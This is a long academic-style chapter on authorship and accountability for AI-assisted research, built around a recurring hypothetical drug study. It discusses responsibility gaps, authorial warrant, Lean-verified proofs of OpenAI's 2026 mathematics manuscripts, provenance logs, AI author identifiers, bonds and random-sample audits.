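In radically collaborative research, specialists at many institutions each do a part that the others could not do, and nobody has a central view that brings the parts together, as Prony did. The chapter's examples are medical trials at many sites, high-energy physics and climate modelling. There is a lot to know, and each group also makes judgement calls, such as whether to count a patient's headache as a side effect. These calls depend partly on which mistakes the group thinks are worse. If 40 hospitals make them differently, it may be impossible for anyone to reconstruct how the choices shaped the result. Kukla (2012), in *Author TBD*, had already concluded that the most respected kind of medical research is in an important sense unauthored, and that ghostwriting by drug companies extends accepted practice instead of breaking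 sharply with it.

One response is to treat the group itself as the author, though a person must still reply when a journal writes to the group. In a review of *Scientific Collaboration and Collective Knowledge*, the book containing the chapter, Kasirzadeh points out that treating the group as the author does not solve the problem, because one must then explain how the group's responsibility relates to that of its members.

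Habgood-Coote thinks Huebner, Kukla and Winsberg are half right. Credit for radically collaborative work is easy to assign, since everyone who contributed deserves it, but nobody is in a position to defend all of the work. The OPERA case suggests that even this view may be too pessimistic about accountability as a whole. No member could have vouched for every part of the measurement, yet the collaboration explained the error, corrected it and changed its leaders. The argument that nobody can defend the whole is stronger for climate models that have grown over decades. Levy (2024), in *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, describes models whose development nobody can now retrace.

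### Guarantors and contributor statements

In 1997, Drummond Rennie, Veronica Yank and Linda Emanuel proposed replacing authors with contributors, who would each be credited with specific work, and guarantors, who would take responsibility for the whole. Journals kept authors, but some added a statement of who did what, and the *BMJ* also asks for a guarantor who accepts full responsibility, had access to the data and controlled the decision to publish.

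Naming a guarantor gives readers one person to ask, and works well when a senior researcher can oversee a small group. In *Responsibility for scientific misconduct in collaborative papers*, Helgesson and Eriksson (2017) think this approach fails in large collaborations. People collaborate because they lack one another's expertise, so the guarantor often cannot verify a colleague's work. Even if she could, redoing everyone's checks would take so much work that most collaborations would not be worthwhile. It is fair to hold her responsible for how the project fits together, but not for fraud she had no reason to suspect.

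Blaming every author is worse. Helgesson and Eriksson cite a count in which the eight scientists with the most retractions had more than 320 co-authors on their problematic papers, most of whom may have done nothing wrong. arXiv's one-year ban has the same problem, because an unchecked chatbot reference in a paper like the 2015 one could in principle get more than 5,000 physicists banned.

Helgesson and Eriksson would hold a co-author responsible for misconduct only if she took part in it, encouraged it, or knew of or suspected it and failed to respond appropriately. Contributor statements help investigators apply this rule by showing who did the part that contains the fault. They also matter under the European code of conduct, which makes all authors fully responsible for a paper unless the paper specifies otherwise.

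But the most widely used format, CRediT, was designed to give people credit. It sorts contributions into 14 roles, such as software, formal analysis and supervision. Habgood-Coote objects that it assigns no responsibilities, and that large collaborations may find it impractical to record who did what on each paper. He would replace authors with four roles: contributor, writer, guarantor and spokesperson. The spokesperson would coordinate replies to criticism and decisions about retraction. His own paper lists about 40 contributors but names him alone in the other three roles. For radically collaborative work, he admits the guarantor's place might have to stay empty, unless some members did more work to qualify or the group took the role collectively. Leaving it empty would at least be honest, and readers could treat the paper with more caution.

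### Levy's challenge

Levy uses these large teams to attack COPE's reason for refusing to accept AI systems as authors. His argument has four steps:

1. COPE excludes AI systems because they cannot take responsibility for a paper, which Levy understands as being able to answer for it.
2. In much of modern science, many human co-authors cannot answer for the whole paper either, and sometimes nobody can.
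3. Journals accept these people as authors anyway.
4. Therefore, being unable to answer for a whole paper cannot by itself disqualify an AI system.

Levy sees three ways to respond. Journals could drop responsibility as a condition of authorship and credit anyone who makes a substantial intellectual contribution, in which case some AI systems may already qualify. They could enforce the condition strictly, which would exclude AI but also demote many scientists to "authorship-lite" and leave some important papers with no authors. Or they could require each author to answer only for their own contribution. Levy considers this the least disruptive option, and notes that it would still exclude AI, because an AI system cannot take responsibility even for its own part.

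Gert Helgesson, co-author of the 2017 paper on misconduct, and William Bülow replied that the ICMJE rule already means the third option. In The Ethics Blog's summary of their view, nobody can be responsible for an entire study, sometimes not even the first author. An author is responsible for the part she understands. If she suspects a problem elsewhere in the study, she must raise it and help get it investigated.

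Both sides accept that human co-authors often cannot answer for a whole paper and that AI cannot take responsibility for anything. They disagree about whether authorship ever required a person to answer for the whole paper. If it did, journals apply the rule inconsistently, as Levy has shown. If authors need only answer for their own part and help with investigations, most human authors meet that standard and AI systems do not.

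Helgesson and Bülow have the better reading of ICMJE's text, since it only requires an author to see that questions about the work are investigated. Levy objects that this duty demands too little, because a research coordinator with no part in the science could perform it. But the coordinator would still fail ICMJE's other authorship criteria, and Helgesson and Bülow also require each author to answer for her own work. In an earlier blog post, *AI Authorship*, Levy called it arbitrary to demand responsibility of machines when humans escape it. Humans don't escape it on Helgesson and Bülow's reading, so his objection fails. It succeeds against anyone who defends the ban on AI authorship by claiming that every human author can answer for the entire paper.

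Pär Segerdahl, who edits The Ethics Blog, would exclude AI at an earlier stage. He doubts that a system that cannot critically judge its own ideas makes any intellectual contribution. This is a less secure basis for the rule, because agents can already criticise their own drafts, and people will disagree about when that counts as judgement.

### Does the precedent cover AI agents?

Large collaborations show that science can work without an author who understands everything, but not that it can work when nobody understands a particular part. Habgood-Coote gives a precise way to distinguish the two cases. He treats publishing a paper as a group's assertion of a set of claims, *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, and sets out four rules for who must know them.

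| Rule | The group may publish only if | 2015 Higgs paper | Drug study |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Every author knows every claim | Fails | Fails |
| One | At least one author knows every claim | Probably fails | Fails |
| Distributed | At least one author knows each claim | Probably passes | Fails |
| Collective | The group as a whole knows the claims | Passes, if groups can know things | Hard to see how it could pass |

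The drug study fails the distributed rule because none of its authors can explain why the regression used that column. In OPERA, by contrast, questions about the timing eventually reached people who could inspect the cable. Levy's examples give journals a reason to relax the first two rules, but not the third.

Human science sometimes breaks the third rule too. It uses climate models that nobody can retrace, and scientists constantly use statistical software whose code they have never read. However, many other groups have compared the models with observations, and a popular statistics program has had thousands of users who could notice a fault. An agent usually writes an analysis script for one paper, so the script has no such history. Scientists also tend to regard an untraceable part of a model as a weakness, so the existing ones are a poor reason to accept more.

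Sanctions also work differently for physicists in a large collaboration and people who run AI agents. A physicist who is careless with a calibration risks her colleagues' trust and her next job, and one who thinks a result is premature can refuse to sign the paper, as some members of OPERA did. A person who runs an agent also risks her reputation, but she may be unable to tell which part of the work was careless, so the threat of losing her reputation helps her less in deciding what to check.

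A team that divides its responsibilities properly can still use agents. If one of the drug study's authors had taken charge of the regression and studied the code until she could defend it, the paper would have met the distributed rule for that claim, whoever wrote the code. This becomes harder as the work grows. When a physics collaboration adds a new component to its detector, it normally brings in people who understand that component. Four authors who give their agent another analysis to run add a part to the paper without adding anyone to the team. Suppose an agent-written paper has 20 such parts, and one person needs a week to understand each well enough to answer for it. The four authors would need five weeks each, and if the agent produced a paper like that every week, they would fall further behind with each one they signed.

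## Whether a person can be responsible for a claim they do not understand

Authors who fall behind in checking their agent's papers can still sign them. Each paper then has a named person behind it, but that person may be unable to say why its claims are true. This suggests a short argument that such signatures mean very little:

1. A person is responsible for a claim only if she had enough control over how it arose and enough knowledge of the grounds for it.
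2. Someone who signs an AI-generated claim may have had neither.
3. In that case she is not responsible for the claim, and her signature is nominal: it puts a name on the paper without giving readers anyone who can answer for it.

The first step is false for liability, since an employer may have to pay compensation for an error it neither controlled nor knew about. It is more plausible for blame and answerability.

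### The responsibility gap

Philosophers made this argument long before AI systems could draft papers. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), starts from how people normally assign responsibility for machines. The operator is responsible for what a machine does when it works as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible when it doesn't. For example, the person who lit a candle is responsible if it burns a house down in normal use, but the manufacturer is responsible if it explodes. This is fair because the operator can learn from the manual what the machine will do, and so has control over it.

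Machines that learn don't fit this scheme. One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that keeps adapting to the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and he misses a meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Engineers also can't read what a neural network has learned. They can only give it test inputs and see what it does. Matthias calls the result a responsibility gap, because nobody has enough control over the machine's behaviour to be justly held responsible for it. He thinks society can't do without such machines and must therefore find a way to deal with the gap.

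Research agents seem to fit his description. A developer cannot predict which column an agent will choose in an unfamiliar data file. The terms of use tell users to check the output but can't specify what the agent will do, so users have responsibility without the control that a manual provides.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have signalled that they want to surrender. The more the aircraft makes its own decisions, the less fair it seems to blame its programmers or the officer who sent it, and Sparrow does not think the machine itself could be responsible either. He concludes that it would be wrong to use such weapons, because a war can be just only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it. By analogy, nobody should publish a claim if no one can be responsible for it.

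Sparrow accepts that having a person approve every attack would avoid the problem for a while, but he expects this to end as battles get faster and the human becomes a disadvantage. Something similar may already be happening in software. At the company that He and colleagues studied, human review failed to keep up with AI output.

The aircraft kills people before anyone can intervene, but an agent's wrong regression misleads no readers until somebody publishes it. Even if the author had no control over how the agent chose the column, she normally has complete control over whether the result appears under her name. That is enough control for her to be responsible, so the argument that she is not has to rest mainly on what she knew.

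Matthias has a reply to the suggestion that she should simply have found out. He describes a system that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a senior pathologist, and notes that nobody would need it if an expert could check every diagnosis. His point holds when checking takes as much skill and time as doing the work. But she needed an agent to run the drug study's regression, while seeing which column it had used took only a few minutes of reading. When checking is that much easier than doing the work, an author can get most of the benefit of an agent and still know what she is signing.

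### Choosing a system one cannot check

An author cannot catch some errors, but a common reply is that she is still at fault for choosing to use a system she couldn't check. Similarly, a driver who sets off without testing her brakes is to blame for the crash, even if she could not have stopped the car by then. Matthias allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without warning buyers of the dangers, though he regards this as a separate question.

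This reply covers many of the cases that matter in research. An author may be at fault for using an untested agent, for using a tested agent on data very different from its test data, or for producing more papers than she could read.

A reasonable choice can turn out badly without anyone being at fault. Suppose that a laboratory's statisticians choose the wrong column in 3% of analyses, and careful tests show that an agent does so in 1%. Over 1,000 analyses, switching to the agent would prevent about 20 errors, so it would be odd to blame anyone for switching. About ten analyses would still be wrong. Their authors made the same sensible choice as everyone else, and if no practical check would have caught the errors, nobody is at fault. The responsibility gap is therefore real, but much narrower than Matthias suggests.

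The reply also leaves the author unable to justify the claim itself. An author who recklessly chose to use an agent may fully deserve a penalty, but she can explain only why she used it, not why the regression is right. Sometimes the author also had little say in the choice. If a supervisor insists on the agent and sets the deadline, blaming the student who signed would make her a moral crumple zone.

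### Taking responsibility for bad luck

The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Most people would be appalled if the driver said it was just bad luck and had nothing to do with him. Several philosophers have tried to explain why, and their explanations also apply to an author whose sensible choice turned out badly.

Enoch (2011), in *Being Responsible, Taking Responsibility, and Penumbral Agency*, distinguishes between being responsible and taking responsibility. People are responsible for their own actions whether they admit it or not. They cannot make themselves responsible for something remote from them, such as Thomas Jefferson's owning slaves. Enoch calls the area in between the penumbra of a person's agency. It includes the actions of her young children and the consequences of her own actions that she could not control.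 She is not responsible for these unless she takes responsibility, which she sometimes has a moral duty to do.

Wolf (2001), in *The Moral of Moral Luck*, puts more weight on character. She thinks it is a virtue, though one without a name, to accept responsibility for the harm one happens to cause. *Being Moved*, a thesis about her account, describes this virtue as a willingness to take responsibility for more than one is rationally "on the hook for". An author with this virtue would help repair the damage from a faulty analysis without first working out whether anyone could prove she had been careless.

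Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), thinks that the driver owes the family an answer even before he volunteers one. In his view, a person has a duty to answer for a harm if she caused or contributed to it and already had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind. She need not be at fault. An author whose paper leads a hospital to use a harmful dose meets both conditions, and her co-authors and the agent's engineers probably do too. Kiener therefore thinks that AI creates an abundance of responsibility, not a gap. But nobody can question all these people, and it would be arbitrary to single one out. If one of them volunteers to answer for the harm, it is fair to require her to do so.

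A person can sign a paper to accept responsibility for it before anything has gone wrong, so that a reader with a complaint does not have to choose among four authors, a university and a software company.

In *Moral entanglement*, Goetze (2021) distinguishes three meanings of "taking responsibility": accepting fault, assuming obligations and fulfilling them. An author who signs a paper can assume an obligation to investigate complaints, and fulfil it by investigating them. But she cannot make herself blameworthy for an error that no reasonable check would have found, just as confessing to a theft she did not commit would not make her guilty of it. When a journal asks authors to "take full responsibility" for AI output, the only part they can take on regardless of fault is the obligation to put things right.

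The main objection is that this gives readers an apology but no reasons. Kiener says explicitly that a person can answer for a harm without being able to explain it in any detail. His lorry driver can say he did his best and the failure was beyond his control. That may be much of what the child's parents need to hear from him, but a doctor who asks about a drug study wants to know whether the drug works. Sparrow's standard is more demanding. He thinks the relatives of people killed in war are entitled to know who was responsible and what that person's reasons were.

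Kiener has a partial answer, which he takes from Gardner. When someone fails to do what she had reason to do, that reason remains as a reason to do the next best thing. For an author who has published a false claim, the next best thing is to find and correct the error, which is far more useful than an apology. She can do this only if she, or someone she can call on, understands the analysis well enough to find the error.

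### Authorial warrant

Mirończuk (2026), in *When disclosure rules are not enough*, argues that responsible authorship requires authorial warrant, his term for a contributor's capacity to understand, justify and defend the claims in her own contribution. He argues that her responsibility for a claim is "substantive rather than merely nominal" only if she has enough access to the reasons for it, and that final approval is not sufficient. Floridi has suggested that someone who designs a literary work and selects from what a model writes can be accountable for the result, but Mirończuk thinks that a scientific claim needs an author who can also defend it.

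He develops Levy's suggestion that authors should answer only for their own contributions and applies it claim by claim, without requiring anyone to have warrant for a whole paper.

Authors can delegate some work without putting their warrant at risk. Mirończuk calls delegation routine if it does not ordinarily affect the substance of the author's judgement, as with formatting or language editing, and cognitive if the author uses a model's output as a basis for deciding what to claim or how to support it. The same task can be either. Having a model collect possible references is routine if the author assesses each one and searches for others where completeness matters. It is cognitive if the author treats the model's list as the relevant literature, because the list then in effect determines what counts as evidence.

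Mirończuk permits cognitive delegation as long as the author evaluates the result in a way that suits the task. He lists six tasks, with a typical risk and a question that the author should be able to answer about each. In shortened form, they are:

| Task given to the model | Typical risk | Question for the author |
|---|---|---|
| Editing language | The meaning shifts | Do I understand and accept the change? |
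| Searching the literature | Invented or missing sources | Do I know why these sources matter? |
| Programming and analysis | Faulty code or assumptions | Can I explain the procedure? |
| Interpreting results | Adopting someone else's frame | Can I defend this reading without relying on the model's word? |
| Choosing a method | A hidden effect on the results | Can I say why this method suits the question? |
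| Framing the study | The model takes over the question | Is this still my research question? |

The drug study's submitting author fails on the third row because her only ground for the regression was the agent's draft, and Mirończuk does not accept a model's output as sufficient justification for a claim. He would test her warrant by questioning her about the evidence, assumptions and method without a model to help her, as examiners do at a thesis defence. He acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether such questioning measures warrant accurately or is fair to everyone.

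Tursunbayeva (2026) argues in *Beyond AI disclosure* that journals should regulate whether someone can defend each claim, rather than which tools researchers use. She holds that responsible research with AI needs a named human who can reconstruct and defend every claim that enters the scholarly record, and that no gain in efficiency justifies publishing a claim nobody can defend. This requirement resembles Habgood-Coote's distributed rule, under which at least one author must know each claim, but it is stricter, because a person might know from good evidence that a claim is true and still be unable to reconstruct the reasoning that led to it.

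### Can evidence of reliability replace understanding?

Scientists can defend some claims without knowing how they were produced. A chemist who reports the mass of a sample may not know how the electronics in her balance work. If someone questions the figure, she shows them the calibration record, and nobody says she is only nominally responsible for it. Some philosophers hold that a belief can be justified because it comes from a reliable process, even if the believer does not know how the process works. If they are right, an author might be justified in believing an AI agent's result because she has good evidence that the agent is reliable.

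Matthias would object. He writes that even if 97% of lifts work almost perfectly, this does not rule out errors and so does not help settle who is responsible for them. That is a fair point about a particular failure, but it is too strict as a general rule for science. No instrument is guaranteed to be free of errors, and a scientist who reports a measurement with a known margin of error has given a good reason to believe it.

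Mirończuk takes a middle position. He says an author need not be able to produce the delegated result from scratch, and he accepts comparing results with reference data as a suitable check on an analysis. But he also wants the author to be able to explain the procedure, which the chemist could do only in outline. Tursunbayeva would probably be stricter, because she criticises policies based only on whether the content is valid.

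The comparison with an instrument works only if the tests are good enough, and a short run of successes is weaker evidence than it seems. If an agent makes no column errors in 100 test analyses, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3% (at 95% confidence). Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 error-free analyses.

The tests must also resemble the case at hand. Suppose an agent chooses the wrong column in 20% of files that contain two columns with similar names, but in only 0.2% of other files. If files with similar column names make up 4% of the tests, the agent's overall error rate is about 1%. An author whose file has two such columns might rely on that figure when her real risk is 20%. Laboratory balances also fail under some conditions, but scientists have had a long time to learn which ones.

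Researchers can check an agent's regressions against thousands of analyses whose answers are known, and a machine-checked proof can be reliable even if nobody understands every step. But researchers have no known answers for checking a new explanation of why a drug works, or a judgement that the drug is worth giving to patients. A good record on regressions is weak evidence that such claims are right, so somebody still has to understand the argument for them.

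Evidence that an AI agent is reliable can support its routine, repeatable results, but the author still has to know how the agent was tested and why those tests apply to her data, and be able to defend both. If she merely repeats the developer's claim that the agent is 99% accurate, she is taking its reliability on trust as well as its results.

### Thinking that one understands

Both kinds of warrant depend on authors knowing what they understand, and authors may be poor judges of this. Messeri and Crockett (2024), as Mirończuk summarises them, warn that AI can give scientists "illusions of understanding", in which they believe they understand more than they do and find it harder to notice that their questions and methods are getting narrower. An author who has read an agent's clear account of a regression may sincerely say she understands the regression when she has only found the account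 easy to follow.

This is a problem for any rule that relies on authors to assess themselves. A better test is to ask for something that is not in the agent's report. The submitting author could try to predict what the regression would show if it used the readings from before treatment. Someone who understands the analysis would expect almost no drug effect on those readings, since the patients had not yet taken the drug. If she had thought of this, she might have found the error.

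Understanding can also fade, which matters because readers often have questions about a paper long after publication. In a randomised study by Barcaui (2025), which Mirończuk cites, undergraduates with unrestricted use of ChatGPT scored lower on a test after 45 days than those who used traditional study methods. Mirończuk cautions that studies of this kind do not cover experienced scientists. Still, an author would be sensible to write down her reasons for accepting an analysis while she remembers them.

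### Three versions of the drug study

How much a signature achieves depends on what the signer could have known. In the drug study as described so far, the submitting author had the code and the data file on her computer and opened neither. Matthias's responsibility gap does not arise, because she could have had the control and knowledge that he thinks responsibility requires. She is to blame for not checking. By Mirończuk's standard, her responsibility was still nominal, because she could not have defended the regression on the day she signed. But her signature does more than identify someone to punish, since she has the files and can trace the error and publish a correction when a reader complains. The signature failed only as an assurance that somebody had looked at the code and data, which is probably what readers valued most.

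Now suppose that privacy rules allowed the agent, but none of the authors, to read the patients' records. The authors had first tested the agent on 300 old trials with known results, including 100 with confusingly similar columns, and it had chosen the right column every time. It then chose the wrong one in their own study. Using the agent was reasonable, and nobody is at fault. If a journal asked the submitting author why she had believed the regression, she could describe the tests. That would be an honest answer by Gardner's standard, because the tests were her reason at the time, but she could not explain why the agent chose the wrong column.

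Her signature would still be worth having, because she would be vouching for the tests. If the agent turned out to have failed, she would also have to ask whoever holds the records for a new analysis, correct the paper and tell other users about the failure. The authors should state in the paper that its main result rests on the agent's track record and that none of them saw the data. Doctors could then treat the regression like a reading from an instrument that might be wrong up to 3% of the time on files like this one. The authors would still have to defend the conclusion that patients should take the drug, since the tests did not cover it.

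In the last version, the privacy rules are the same but nobody tested the agent. The submitting author could neither check the regression nor point to any evidence that it was likely to be right. She is to blame for publishing the claim because she knew she had no grounds for it, even though the case looks like a responsibility gap. (She might not be to blame if the developer had shown her convincing but false test results.) Her signature gives the journal someone to contact and penalise, and the prospect of a penalty might have made her more careful. She can also agree to a retraction. But she can't give any reason to believe the regression, and without help she can't find out what went wrong.

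Tursunbayeva's rule would keep this claim out of the scholarly record, which seems right for a result that could change the dose patients receive. The author could still publish the more modest claim that an untested agent obtained this result from records she was not allowed to see, and that someone with access should check it. She fully understands that claim and could defend all of it.

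## Alternatives to individual sign-off

If an author cannot defend a claim, readers cannot take their signature as assurance that it is right. Several proposals would use other means, such as a proof-checking program, a log file or a company's money, to provide that assurance or a better way to correct and pay for errors.

### Machine-checked proofs

Formal verification comes closest to making the signer's understanding unnecessary. A mathematician or language model writes a theorem and its proof in the language of a proof assistant such as Lean. Lean's kernel, a small program, accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms and from results it has already accepted. The check is the same regardless of who wrote the proof or whether anyone understands it. Experts can inspect the kernel, and independent programs can repeat its checks.

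Mathematicians wanted such a check long before language models existed, because some proofs relied on computer calculations that nobody could follow by hand. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. They reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 cases, which took more than 1,000 hours of computer time to check. Many mathematicians were uneasy about accepting the proof. In 2005, Georges Gonthier, working with Benjamin Werner, finished checking a later version of the proof, including the computer's part, in the proof assistant Coq, so readers had to trust only Coq and the statement of the theorem.

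Thomas Hales had a similar problem with his proof of the Kepler conjecture, that equal spheres cannot be packed more densely than greengrocers stack oranges. After he announced the proof in 1998, a team of 12 referees worked on it for years and reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not certify all the computer calculations. Hales then led a project of more than 20 people to formalise the whole proof, which they finished in 2014.

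A person still has to confirm that the formal statement says what its title claims. For spheres of radius 1, whose centres are at least 2 apart, Hales's formal theorem says that every arrangement has some constant *c* such that, for all *r* ≥ 1,

*N*(*r*) ≤ (π/√18)*r*³ + *cr*²

where *N*(*r*) is the number of centres within distance *r* of a fixed point. The word "density" does not appear. A reader has to see that *N*(*r*)/*r*³ is roughly the share of a large ball that the spheres fill, that the last term covers what happens at the edge, and that π/√18 is about 0.74. If somebody had typed 3 instead of 2 for the distance between centres, the theorem would still be true and a proof assistant would still accept a proof of it, but it would not be Kepler's conjecture. Lean also lets users leave a gap with the word "sorry" or add axioms of their own, so someone has to make sure that the finished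 proof does neither.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026) announced the largest test of this approach so far. The company sorted the 722 manuscripts it released on 6 October into 372 families of related results. It supplied Lean proofs for many of them and warned that some of the others could contain errors. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof in late November. If each family has one main result, about 216 main results still lacked one.

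OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after releasing them because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error broke an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problems. If OpenAI did find them itself within a day of publishing, it could presumably have found them before publication.

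Nobody has checked all 722 manuscripts, so the three withdrawals don't show that the error rate is very low. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that he suspects there are more errors. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly worried about the results without Lean proofs.

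Poor writing makes checking harder. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the manuscripts AI slop that he would probably have deleted if a stranger had emailed them. A mathematician writing in ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile was more positive about the papers he looked at and thought they cited other mathematicians better.

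A Lean proof may not support the argument in the paper. For example, in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a true statement, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1, and a wrong proof of it, which factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². At *x* = 0 the expression equals 1, but this product equals −1. When asked to write the argument in Lean, the model produced a proof with the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), which Lean accepted even though the original proof was wrong.

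Bastounis and his co-authors found similar mismatches in OpenAI's best-known result, its September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion and carries a $1 million prize. The paper claims a bound that requires control of four extra derivatives of a function, but the closest Lean theorem requires five and is therefore weaker. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different argument. The researchers do not claim that the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

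A mathematician who uses the paper's four-derivative bound in her own work is relying on a claim that the cited Lean theorem does not establish. The Lean proof replaces the author's assurance that the main theorem is true, but someone still has to take responsibility for the text.

Lean also cannot establish who deserves credit. Two mathematicians who were working on Navier–Stokes, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, allege that OpenAI had access to their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies the allegations. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prize for the problem, has said only that it is "apparently" solved and that the proof needs examining, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*.

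### Records of how a result was made

Most scientific claims have no formal proof, so readers who doubt a claim need to know how it was produced. *Inspectable AI for Science* (Binkyte, Abuaddba and colleagues, 2026) proposes that researchers document their use of AI as a "research object" that others can inspect, as they already can with datasets and software. The object would contain the model's name and version, its settings, the prompts, the outputs, and a record of what people changed afterwards. A one-page inspection card would summarise it.

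Mo wants software to create such records automatically and to track which conclusions depend on which data. If someone corrected a data file, the system would flag everything based on it. In the drug study, this could have given the authors a list of every table and sentence that relied on the wrong column. A log restrains nobody unless someone reads it, so Mo claims too much in describing observable workflows as the technical substitute for the reputation and sanctions that restrain human researchers. Logs are mainly useful for answering questions and making corrections, since they can show what an agent did even when nobody can establish why.

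Binkyte and colleagues made a card for a literature review that they had drafted with a language model. The card lists the model's settings and states that the authors verified every interpretation, claim and reference. A reader can compare the settings with the log, but has to trust the authors about the verification. To keep peer review anonymous, they removed the transcripts from the public version and published hashes instead. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. A matching hash can show that a log is unchanged since the authors recorded it, but not that it was complete. Rerunning the model would not show that either, because the same prompt can produce a different answer.

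Companies may not want to release full records. An independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study had asked AI companies to disclose the prompts and computing time behind their mathematical results. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that OpenAI released neither the prompts nor the time spent on each problem. Readers can check a Lean proof without this information, but they would find it much harder to assess an analysis of confidential patient data.

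### Identifiers for AI authors

*AICID* (Vidal and Monperrus, 2026) proposes a public register that would give each AI author a permanent identifier, modelled on ORCID, which identifies human researchers. Each entry would name the underlying model and version and link to the ORCID record of at least one human operator, who would have to log in to create the entry. If a paper contained fabricated data, the journal could follow the link to the person responsible. An early version is online, and Vidal and Monperrus want a non-profit organisation to run the register.

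The proposed identifier responds to a real problem. In an experiment called Project Rachel, an automated "researcher" published more than a dozen papers, and a journal editor invited it to review a manuscript. An editor with a complaint about one of those papers would have had no standard way to find the system's operator. An identifier would have added little to the drug study, which already has four named authors.

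The register depends on operators being honest. Vidal and Monperrus suggest that publishers could use identifiers to reject AI-authored manuscripts when they arrive, which gives operators a good reason not to register. Operators may also decide whether a new model counts as a new author, so an operator could retire an identifier with three retractions and start again with a new one. The register could prevent this by displaying all of an operator's systems together. A more basic weakness is that ORCID may require only a confirmed email address, so the link could lead to a person who does not exist. Even a real operator may be unable to explain the paper or pay for any harm.

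### Organisations that answer for their systems

An organisation usually has more money and staff than a single operator. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in August 2026, says its system generated the arguments but the company takes responsibility for their correctness. This is close to Floridi's suggestion that a machine could get the credit while people remain answerable. After the October release, OpenAI revised 14 manuscripts within about a day, which few academic groups could have done. It has also promised to keep earlier versions public when it makes corrections, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

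An organisation can, however, choose who examines its work. On 26 October, OpenAI announced three more results. One was a claimed disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how quickly computers can solve certain logic problems. OpenAI published that proof and invited experts, including two of the people who formulated the hypothesis, to examine it. SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999* reports that the experts worked unpaid and said their involvement did not certify the result. For another result, in quantum physics, OpenAI withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it.

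The day before, the advisory group had recommended against choosing the first readers in advance, because this leads to unequal access, borrowed reputation and biased selection. It preferred scientific repositories that the company does not control. This is good advice, because outsiders need to read a proof before they can question it. They could not read this one, so OpenAI was answerable only to the committee for that result.

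Taking responsibility also had few consequences for OpenAI. In Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026), about the August results, the mathematician Fournier-Facio says the company should meet the same academic standards as everyone else. But OpenAI has no university to investigate it, and it paid nobody when it withdrew the three manuscripts.

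Under a bond scheme, the organisation would deposit money with a journal or repository before publishing, and lose some of it whenever somebody demonstrated a serious fault. Part of the money could go to whoever found the fault. A Swiss-based project called ERROR is a partial precedent. It pays reviewers to look for mistakes in published papers and adds a bonus for serious ones, though the authors do not put up the money.

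Suppose checking a paper costs a reader $200, 5% of papers have a serious fault, and a check finds 80% of those faults. A reader would then find a serious fault in 4% of the papers she checked, so the reward would have to exceed $5,000 to be worth her time. If the organisation reduced its fault rate to 1%, the reward would have to exceed $25,000. The reward therefore has to rise as the papers improve, or readers will stop checking. Somebody independent would also have to decide what counts as a serious fault, and small laboratories might be unable to afford the deposit.

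Insurance would spread the cost of errors, and insurers could charge careless organisations more, as they can with engineering firms. But errors by one AI system tend to occur together. If each of 1,000 papers independently had a 1% chance of causing a claim, the insurer could expect about ten claims and rarely more than 20. If a software update had a 1% chance of causing claims on all 1,000, the average would still be ten, but the insurer would usually face no claims and occasionally face 1,000. No journal seems to require a bond or insurance for AI-generated papers yet.

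### Audits of random samples

An insurer, funder or journal would need to know how often an organisation's papers are wrong, and could estimate this by checking a random sample. If 5% of the papers are faulty, the chance that *n* randomly chosen papers are all sound is 0.95ⁿ. For 60 papers this is just under 5%, so an auditor who checks 60 has about a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty paper.

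That calculation assumes that auditors find the fault in every faulty paper they check. If they noticed only 30% of faults, about the share that peer reviewers caught in trials with planted errors, they would have only a 60% chance of finding at least one by checking 60 papers. They would need to check about 200 papers to bring that chance back to 95%.

Finding a single fault also proves little. An organisation with a fault rate of 1% would have a 45% chance of at least one faulty paper in a sample of 60. Three or more would be much stronger evidence of a higher rate, since an organisation with a 1% rate would have that many only about 2% of the time. Auditors therefore have to count the faults rather than treat the first one as proof of a serious problem.

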